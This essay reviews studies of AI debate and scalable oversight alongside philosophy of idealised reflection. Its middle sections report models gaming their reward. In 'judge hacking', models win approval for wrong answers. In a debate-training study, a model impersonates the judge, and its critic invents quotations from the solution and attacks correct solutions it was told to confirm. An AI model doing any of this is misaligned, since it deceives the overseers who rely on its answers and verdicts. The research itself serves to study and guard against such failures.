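A person who thinks alone may never come across the best objection to their view, but a debate can supply it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement on a specific point and said how confident they were. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

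After the debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 answers) to 57.6% (53 of 92). In a comparison group, participants could question a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, true or false, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate group had started below chance, and random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 answers right about 9% of the time. The debates corrected some mistaken beliefs, but it is less certain that they left people better than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

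Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something general from a debate. After reading about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, for example, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy on these related questions was 58.4%, close to the result for the question debated. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the difference between the two results could plausibly be as large as 13 or 15 points in either direction.

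The accuracy of a majority vote among people's separate verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident people raised the accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. In groups that talked after reading the debate, discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

The same debates had mixed effects on language models weaker than the debaters. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% correct to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could have been chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers wrote false beliefs into some models' instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4% correct before the debate to 20% after it, but Claude Sonnet 4 went from 13% to 8%. These models may only have been playing a part, so this is weak evidence about how a person with a sincere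 false belief would respond.

Discussion among models sometimes favoured the wrong side. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority who were right switched to the wrong answer 17% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right answer 9% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11% and 28%. If copies of a person behave like copies of a model, it would be better to let the copies in HCH answer separately than to have them talk until they agree.

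Researching a question further does not necessarily correct a first impression either. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They gave an initial probability, read an answer by GPT-4 and researched the question online. Half of them also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its claims.

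The extra questions gave no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. This happened even though they had more time, more evidence and a reason to be careful. Idealised judgement depends on people finding their mistakes when they reason for longer, but here longer reasoning often seems to have reinforced GPT-4's mistakes.

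Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known 2022 study, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. But on the factual questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the conversations may not have done any harm. Even so, people could have got these results by answering when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't. That strategy works while the model is usually right, but it doesn't check the model's answers.

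In a preliminary experiment by the same team, 192 people used an older model, GPT-3.5, to answer similar questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who talked to it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. Recchia and colleagues do not treat their results as evidence against longer debates, which they did not test.

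### More convincing without being more correct

The AI systems in these experiments were not trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training rewards whatever arguments win the judge's approval, good or bad, so it can lead to judge hacking, in which a model becomes more convincing to its judge without becoming more correct.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small model answer a standard set of school mathematics problems, judge its answers without seeing the correct ones, and train on its own verdicts. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by giving the model little room to reason. When it could reason normally, it made fewer mistakes and the gap between the two shares was only about 9 to 13 points.

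Training also made the wrong answers more convincing to other judges. A panel of models from three different developers, which approved an answer only if all three agreed, accepted 44% of the wrong answers produced before training and 55% of those produced after it. This is another example of the problem of shared mistakes, but here training had selected for mistakes that judges would miss.

When Zhou told the judge to work through the problem again before giving its verdict, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review. However, this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself, which people can't do for the questions where they most need AI help. Recchia and colleagues' participants also recorded a view before they saw GPT-4's answer, but this didn't protect them because they knew too little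 about surgery or Lojban for that view to be much help.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (Wang, 2026) found a similar pattern in 12 pairings of small models and judges. Approval rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any of the 12. In one pairing, approval rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of the two models improved by about five points. The smaller one did not clearly improve, so the judge was not the only thing limiting its accuracy.

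In one of Wang's examples, a model had to work out how many pictures three people drew in total. It correctly found that they had drawn 5, 8 and 28, but added these to get 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with seven billion parameters, accepted the answer. More accurate judges generally approved fewer of these mistakes. Both studies are single-author preprints that use small models, so they are better evidence that judge hacking can happen than of how severe it is in the largest systems.

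### Debate as a training signal

If training leads a model to make mistakes that its judge misses, adding an opponent with a reason to point them out should help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, but did not yet train models on the results. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also evaluated solutions after hearing only from the proposer.

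The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. On a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, the judge improved by 7 to 16 points, mainly because it stopped approving wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

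Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. This counts somewhat against the idea that a debate approximates a long chain of objections and replies, although in programming one failed test often settles the matter. Rebuttals may matter more for questions where the first objection has a good answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, went further and trained a model through debate. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge instead of a human one. The model, which was similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters, Alice and Bob. Alice solved a mathematics problem, Bob criticised her solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest. The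 researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to hack the judge, and her reward rose while her accuracy fell. She wrote comments as if she were the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge in about 90% of her answers. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

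With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of falling. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The stability matters more than the small gain of about two points, because on questions without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

Debate did not make both players honest. In early trials, Bob, who criticised Alice's solutions, wrote increasingly long criticisms and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit him to 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. Some of his criticisms were sound, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. He learned to attack correct solutions because he was rewarded for it, even when his instructions told him to confirm them. With a weaker judge,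 he invented quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice an extra turn to reply made that judge more reliable, though she used part of it to make accusations and write in capital letters.

In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether or not it favoured Alice. He improved only slowly, although he learned to give accurate verdicts when they trained him to give the verdict himself. The difficulty was therefore in persuading this judge, whereas Irving and colleagues had hoped that in debate it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie.

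Kenton and colleagues describe a less encouraging result from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think easier problems were partly responsible, because the model could already solve most of them and Wells's team had to restrict the model's reasoning. Both teams used mathematics, where a persuasive criticism is either right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion on questions of value.

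### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compares a person's judgement with what the same person would conclude after far longer thought. Ought compared its participants' judgements with those of experts who had read the whole review, while Carro and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues and the training studies compared judgements with correct answers. These comparisons can show that people or models became more accurate, but someone can become more accurate by trusting a reliable source without following its reasoning.

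Evans's pilot came closest to testing this target, which he defines in his slides as one person's judgement after long deliberation and research, for example five days. However, the pilot used professional fact-checkers' verdicts as the target for political statements, and no participant spent more than nine minutes on a judgement. Evans also wanted to study judgements that depend on preferences, which fact-checkers could not supply, but both datasets consisted of factual questions.

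Researchers could collect the missing data on a small scale by asking people for a verdict after an hour's debate about trams, paying them to study the question for three months, and asking them again. But people who had read the debate might spend the three months defending the view it gave them, and the two verdicts would agree for the wrong reason. To avoid this, the researchers could show the debate to a random half of the people and have the other half study the question without it. They would learn whether the two groups tended to agree, but not whether any one person's verdict after the debate matched the one that person would have reached by studying the question without it.

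## Would different routes of reflection reach the same answer?

Two groups who studied trams for three months might disagree because they contained different people. But one person might also reach different conclusions depending on which argument she met first. This possibility is more awkward for idealised judgement, because the definition refers to every line of reasoning she would pursue and so assumes that there is one definite set of such lines.

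### The first argument and the ones after it

Suppose a curator has to decide whether her museum should return a statue that soldiers took from a temple two centuries ago. If she first hears that the soldiers stole it, she will see the decision as one about ownership. She will ask who owned the temple, whether anyone inherited the claim and whether such claims lapse. She won't spend time on visitor numbers, because attracting more visitors wouldn't entitle the museum to keep stolen property. She will conclude that the statue should go back.

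Now suppose the first argument she hears is that two million people a year see the statue in the museum, and only 20,000 would see it in the temple. She will then think the decision is about where the statue does the most good, and ask about conservation, loans and replicas. She will leave out the theft, because everyone who committed or suffered it is dead. She will conclude that the statue should stay in the museum.

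On each route, the person reflecting follows every line of thought she considers relevant. More time would not help, because she has already set the other lines aside. "Every line she would pursue" therefore describes a different set on each route, and the two sets lead to different answers.

Some effects of order are mistakes that idealisation can remove. Suppose each argument a person reads moves her halfway from her current view to its conclusion, and she starts out 50% in favour of returning the statue. If she reads the argument for returning it before the argument against, she rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. In the opposite order, she falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. She would agree that the reading order has no bearing on who should have the statue, and she could correct the mistake by weighing the arguments together. The curator's case is harder because the curator has a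 reason for everything she leaves out.

Idealised judgement lets her see all the lines before she answers, so she could consider both sets together and examine her reasons for leaving things out. She might notice that people still worship at the temple and feel the loss, so it is false that the theft affects nobody alive. One of the two routes would then fail by her own standards, and the order would no longer affect her answer.

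But she may find nothing wrong with either route, and she still has to decide how much ownership counts against access. Suppose she gives the ownership arguments 6 points for returning the statue and the access arguments 8 points for keeping it. If she counts both in full, the statue stays. If she halves the access arguments because they seem beside the point after a theft, the statue goes back, by 6 points to 4. Even when she considers all the arguments together, her answer depends on how she weighs them. She may have had no settled view about the weights until one of the routes gave her one.

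She could also consider the arguments in every possible order and count the verdicts. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, but an idealised reasoner with unlimited copies of herself could try them all. If nearly all the orders lead to the same answer, that answer can reasonably be called hers. If they split 60 to 40, the majority verdict is much less convincing, and it depends on treating every order as equally likely. It would then be more accurate to report that her judgement depends on the order in which she considers the arguments.

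It is unclear how often different routes of reflection lead to different answers. Wei Dai thinks that the conclusions of human philosophy depend on the route taken, and that people who accept a wrong philosophical idea are hard to talk out of it. He cites the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers. This evidence is indirect, since those philosophers are different people and none of them has followed every line of argument. However, many of them have had access to their opponents' arguments for their whole careers and still disagree.

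### Carlsmith on idealised values

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, raises a similar doubt about values. He examines the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it. The "because" means there is no separate fact about value for the idealised version to get right or wrong. This view had been roughly his best guess about what value is.

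Idealisation would be easy for a robot whose builders had written "maximise paperclips" in one part of its program. The builders could give it more knowledge and check that this part stayed the same. A person's values are tangled with her beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, and idealisation is supposed to produce a coherent set of values from them all. Nobody can check that the process has left her values unchanged, because before it finishes she has no definite set of values to compare with the result.

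Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with all the relevant information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons Carlsmith can't understand. It tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became this being, but he would also agree if something had gone wrong as he became it. In a more ordinary case, a novel with no false statements or bad logic turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel may call the change brainwashing, although she would call it insight if she read the novel herself.

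To decide which of these changes count, someone has to choose a procedure for reflection. One option is to give the person all the information there is. But she would still have to settle conflicts between her desires, and Carlsmith doubts that knowing the facts would be enough for this. He also thinks the order in which she learned the facts might affect her conclusions.

The choice of procedure could instead depend on how she now thinks she should reflect. But she may be as torn about that as about her values, and she would have no way to discover that her favoured procedure was bad. Using the procedure she would choose after reflection is circular. Her approval after reflection is also a very weak test of a procedure, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

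It is also hard to say when the procedure should stop. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, and ten more checking every step for another thousand, and asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or another layer of checkers.

He accepts that much may survive these doubts. Hardly any of his possible idealised selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as they could, so he can treat both as mistakes even if those selves disagree about much else. Where they disagree, he regards them as advisers whom he may or may not trust. Choosing which to trust partly creates his values, and no fact about what he would think can settle that choice.

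Idealised judgement avoids the problem of the galaxy-sized brain because it keeps the person's own evidence and standards and allows only reasoning she would accept. The novel is a more serious problem, since the altruist might accept every page as she read it. Whether her idealised judgement is altruistic could then depend on whether she "would pursue" reading the novel.

### Objections to ideal advisers

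Philosophers of well-being had a similar argument in the 1990s about full-information accounts, on which a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully understood every life open to her. Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of these accounts to the intuitions that a person's good must connect with what motivates her and that informed motives are better than uninformed ones.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an online article that crazy88 co-wrote, applies four objections from Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. One is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each moment of her life has its own ideal adviser, and these advisers may disagree.

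Two more objections concern experience. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. A nun's years in a convent would colour her view of life as a nightclub singer, and vice versa. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Someone with a thousand lives in her memory may have gone mad, or may be unable to appreciate any one of them as the person who lived it did.

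Finally, the adviser might see an ordinary life the way we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) begins with choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, where each option would make us a different person. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, describes two objections. First, the adviser's wishes may have no authority over the person, because understanding every life takes emotional capacities that the person may lack. If someone hates chocolate, the fact that an imaginary version of her who loves it would want a chocolate pie gives her no reason to order one. Second, an adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others would have no character of her own on which to base a preference between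 them.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not impossible. He adds that she might accept an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing. Her objections have less force against idealised judgement because it is closer to that limited account.

Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says that the limits idealising accounts remove help to shape how people value things at all. Idealised judgement removes the limit on time, and much of what people care about depends on time being short. Someone with 40 years left has to choose whom to spend them with, and that choice is part of what makes a friendship matter. If she could reflect for 10,000 years, she would have to remember what it was like to have so little time.

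One good reply to Sobel comes from crazy88 and a co-author, who suggest a parliament of versions of the person, drawn from different times and different paths of development, who vote and trade with one another. The disagreeing advisers can then reach a decision without anyone having to live a thousand lives. However, each member still lacks the others' experience, and if most paths lead to madness, most members of a randomly chosen parliament would be mad.

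Yudkowsky suspects that the adviser in the "better off dead" objection has contempt for ordinary life because people feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain. An adviser who compared an ordinary life with her own would therefore see an enormous loss. He thinks any sensible idealisation would have to remove this bias, because it makes preferences inconsistent.

*Against utilitarianism*, Gwern's online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, rejects the assumption that the adviser must never be wrong. Few methods of judging anything could meet that standard. This reply works well for a method of finding out what is good for someone, which only has to be fairly reliable, but less well for a definition, which is wrong if it gives a wrong answer. Idealised judgement is a definition when people use it to say what an AI system should aim at, and a method when they try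 to estimate it.

### From values to beliefs

Most questions people ask an AI system are at least partly about facts, so it matters which of these objections apply to beliefs. *Against utilitarianism* quotes the philosopher David Enoch on why people want their watches to have charged batteries. A watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch, and it tracks the time better in good condition. If whatever the watch showed were the right time, there would be no such reason to charge it.

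Idealising a person's beliefs makes sense because beliefs can be true or false. A bridge will hold a certain load or it won't, and an engineer who has thought about it longer is more likely to know which. If two routes of reflection lead her to opposite conclusions, at least one contains a mistake, and she can look for it or test the bridge. If two routes lead a person to different values, there may be no correct answer to find.

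Rosati's objection about authority is therefore weak when applied to beliefs. The engineer has a reason to believe what her better-informed self believes about the bridge, even if the two have nothing else in common. The "better off dead" objection does not apply either. When advisers from different moments disagree, the problem becomes a practical one, because the engineer can usually give more weight to the adviser with more evidence and a better record.

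The objections about experience apply in part. Judging a bridge doesn't require having lived a particular kind of life, but a radiologist's skill comes from years of practice, and years in one school of economics may make it harder to see what another school has noticed. The choice of standards also remains a problem, because two people can reason perfectly and still disagree if one needs to see 23 black-nosed quokkas to be convinced that all quokkas have black noses and the other needs only 19.

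Beliefs, like values, depend on the order in which a person encounters ideas, though more evidence can reduce this dependence. An economist who first thinks of the minimum wage as a question about prices may spend years on different studies from one who first thinks of it as a question about bargaining power. If both later see the same good experiment, their views will probably move closer together. Philosophy and long-range forecasting offer few such experiments, so beliefs about them depend on order nearly as much as values do.

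### A search that also finds persuasive falsehoods

A longer search turns up more good arguments, but also more bad ones that seem good. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^4,000 possible strings of 1,000 words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but if only one in 10^3,000 were a false argument that a particular person couldn't resist, there would still be 10^1,000 such arguments. Idealised judgement includes only the lines of argument that she would pursue herself, which are far fewer. She is at risk of being misled mainly if she searches systematically, or if something else searches for her. Training a model against a judge is such a search, and it has already taught small models to win approval for wrong answers.

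It isn't easy to say what makes an influence illegitimate. One test Carlsmith considers is whether the influence would have worked regardless of its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, the fact that he convinced you of a particular claim is no reason to believe it. But the test would also count people's attachment to their home towns as illegitimate, since they would have become attached wherever they grew up, and few would call that brainwashing. The test also misses illegitimate influences that work because of their content.

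Christiano's extreme case is an answer that makes everyone who reads it repeat it. Such an answer would satisfy his formal definition of considered judgement. Call the answer V, and suppose the oracle J returns V for every question. A person who consults J reads V and answers V, so R[Q, J] = V for every Q. Then J = R[J], although nobody has thought about any of the questions. This J is one of several fixed points that the definition allows.

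Christiano worries more about weaker versions of V that spread through related questions. He replies that people with access to J could scrutinise their reasoning closely enough to remove errors faster than the errors spread.

A simple model shows what this requires. Suppose each copy in a tree reads ten answers from the level below, and each bad answer has a fixed chance of making her give a bad answer too. Bad answers die out if that chance is below 10% and persist if it is above. While bad answers are rare, a 5% chance roughly halves their share at each level (10 × 0.05 = 0.5). A 20% chance roughly doubles it (10 × 0.2 = 2), until it levels off at about 84%.

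People in HCH check answers by asking copies further questions, which may expose them to more bad answers. If checking makes each copy read 30 answers instead of ten, the dividing line falls from one in ten to one in 30. Checking then helps only if it makes readers much harder to mislead. This seems achievable for arithmetic, where a copy can redo a sum herself. But people checking an argument about justice have the same weaknesses as the person they are checking, and a search for persuasive arguments will tend to find ones that exploit those weaknesses.

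### People in unfamiliar conditions

Dai's main worry about debate and similar methods is that they may push people into conditions where their judgement fails. Someone faced with a kind of question she has never considered may give a confused answer or need a long time to think it through. A debater might also find strange wording that gets past her judgement, much as a jailbreak prompt gets past a chatbot's safety training. All this could happen while the debaters are still in training. Dai also fears that AI will change society faster than people can adjust their ideas to it.

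He thinks people use philosophy to deal with unfamiliar situations, but that philosophy is slow. Idealised judgement allows for this by giving people unlimited time, but its approximations don't, since a judge may have only an hour. The ideal also puts people in stranger conditions than any debate would, because nobody has ever thought for 10,000 years or consulted a million copies of themselves.

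Irving broadly shares the concern but is more optimistic. He suggests that oversight methods could assume people are mostly right about familiar questions, and report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from them. He also thinks that imperfect formal theories of philosophical subjects, such as rational decision, can be useful in the way that Newtonian physics is, which is wrong at very high speeds, but physicists know where it has been tested.

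Dai replied that these theories are wrong on some questions, and that nobody can formally describe the range of questions on which they are right. An AI system that relied on Newtonian physics in a world with adversaries would also be in serious trouble. Irving answered that an AI system might be able to show that a question lies outside the range where a theory is reliable, even if it couldn't convince anyone of a better theory. He accepted that this would limit what people could use their AI systems for, but he thinks the limit would be tolerable unless they were competing with someone who didn't have it.

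Another participant in the discussion thought the worry conflated two kinds of question. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, which is a technical problem that debate is meant to solve. Ethical questions may have no true answer, in which case people have to deliberate about what they want, and better debate would not do that for them. If this is right, pushing people into unfamiliar conditions leads to errors on the first kind of question, but on ethical questions it may change what they want without their making any error.

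### Reflection without a final state

The question assumes that each route reaches an answer. In the online note *alignment is infinite*, Kaarel argues that learning to think better is an endless task. On this view, new ways of thinking will keep appearing, and no procedure written in advance could work out how to use each one safely. People will have to do that themselves, with the best understanding they have at the time.

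He argues mostly from examples. Nobody in 1900 could have understood the internet well enough to prepare for it. Nobody could have understood the axiomatic method in mathematics before people used it, and Kurt Gödel and others found some of its most important features only two millennia after Euclid. He answers the suggestion that there might be one finite master method for all this thinking by saying that mathematics has no such method either. But he thinks many particular problems are finite, including how to make a system that is slightly smarter than humanity and safe to create.

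This is compatible with the theorem that considered judgement always has a settled state, because the theorem holds the person and her few days fixed. If she learns a new way of thinking, she will use the oracle differently, so R and its fixed points change. For example, an equilibrium for someone who has never heard of probability may not be one for someone who has.

Some answers can also stay fixed while inquiry continues without end. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes, and his result still stands after all the mathematics done since. The curator's question might likewise be settled even if philosophy never ended.

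It would be hard to tell whether her reflection had settled, though. Suppose the chance that she changes her mind in year n is 1/n. By year 1,000 the chance is only 0.1%, so she will seem to have made up her mind. But the expected number of changes is about 7.5 in the first 1,000 years and 9.8 in the first 10,000, and it grows without limit. If the chance is 1/n² instead, the expected number never exceeds 1.65. Changes become rare in both cases, so an observer could not easily tell which one applied from their rarity alone.

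### AIs that do human-like philosophy

If people can't finish their reflection in advance, AI systems will have to apply human concepts to cases nobody has thought about. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes this as a large part of what philosophers do. They take a concept such as knowledge or honesty, which people can use in ordinary cases, and work out how it applies to strange ones. He calls the philosophy "human-like" rather than "correct" because there may be no uniquely correct way to extend some concepts. People may still care that AI systems extend these concepts the way people would, even if they can't describe that way.

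Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, since they will be able to work out how humans would extend a concept. Getting them to act on that knowledge is harder, particularly because no experiment in ethics would show whether they had gone wrong.

He doesn't think every philosophical mistake is dangerous, since people make them all the time, usually without serious harm. An AI system also doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to know that it shouldn't kill everyone. He worries more about manipulation. A very capable system could predict how a person would respond to each way of presenting a question. If it knows that she will say yes to one version and no to another, asking her which version would be manipulative doesn't help, because it also has to choose how to word that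 question. The curator's assistant faces this problem when it decides which file to hand her first.

Carlsmith suggests training on examples of excellent human philosophy, particularly those where someone had to apply a principle to a new case in practice. He also suggests letting AI systems reflect on their own values in contained settings and studying the conclusions they reach. Researchers could then test directly whether the order of arguments affects those conclusions, because they can give identical copies of a model the same arguments in different orders, which they can't do with a person.

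In a comment on the essay, Dai objects that human evaluations may become unreliable when a system much more persuasive than the evaluators tries to influence them. He also points out that philosophical traditions disagree so much that many of them must be wrong. Developers would have to either impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce them all, including their mistakes, and he finds neither acceptable. He fears that AI systems will surpass people at most things while remaining worse at philosophy, and that by then it will be too late to stop.

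### Letting people reflect for themselves

Christiano later moved away from hypothetical reflection. In his newer proposal, the AI system keeps people safe, preserves their options and lets them deliberate however they like, then does what they conclude they want. Its goal depends on what people actually conclude rather than on what a simulated person would have concluded in isolation.

A system with that goal might be tempted to influence the conclusion, so Christiano adds a score for each short period, such as an hour. The score depends on how much of their values people would say they had lost by becoming who they were at the end of it. If F is their final rating of how things turned out, from 0 to 1, and lₜ is the share lost in hour t, the system tries to maximise

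F × (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × (1 − l₃) × …

Christiano multiplies the scores because adding them would let a system kill someone, replace her with an obedient robot and offset that hour's low score with many high ones. When scores are multiplied, a single zero makes the total zero. But multiplication also magnifies small losses. If people lost 0.001% of their values every hour, 92% would remain after a year and only about 0.02% after a century. The scores therefore have to treat changes that people welcome as no loss, and distinguish them from changes that somebody has induced people to welcome. Christiano acknowledges that this way of combining scores has many problems, and says it works only if the people giving the scores, with AI help, understand everything relevant that the system understands.

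Real deliberation avoids the problems of simulating a person accurately and of deciding how long to run the simulation. But it follows only one route, so no one learns where the others would have led. A participant in the discussion also pointed out that real people would be living with the AI system and relying on it while they made up their minds, so its early mistakes could affect the result. A designer can prevent this in a hypothetical process by isolating it from the system.

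In another discussion, Christiano gives up more of the ideal. He says an aligned system needs to be competent and to help people stay in control while they reflect in whatever way they prefer, but it does not need to share the values they would have after reflection. By comparison, he trusts his future self's reasoning even though that self will use toasters and textbooks that other people designed, because he has good grounds to think that none of them will steer his thoughts somewhere bad. He hopes to show the same about AI systems without first having a full theory of good reasoning.

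His correspondent replied that people have long experience with toasters and human-written textbooks, but none with advice from a system built out of many short pieces of imitated human thought. Small errors in such advice might do no harm for years, until a hostile AI system learned to exploit them. The correspondent also doubted that a system that couldn't work out someone's considered values would be competent enough in other ways.

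The weaker aim is still much easier to meet, since a system can keep someone safe and well informed without knowing what they will decide. But it can't be entirely neutral. The curator may return the statue if an assistant gives her the file on the theft before the visitor figures, and may keep it if she gets them in the opposite order. The assistant has to choose some order, but it can tell her that the order may affect her answer and offer to take her through the files again in reverse.
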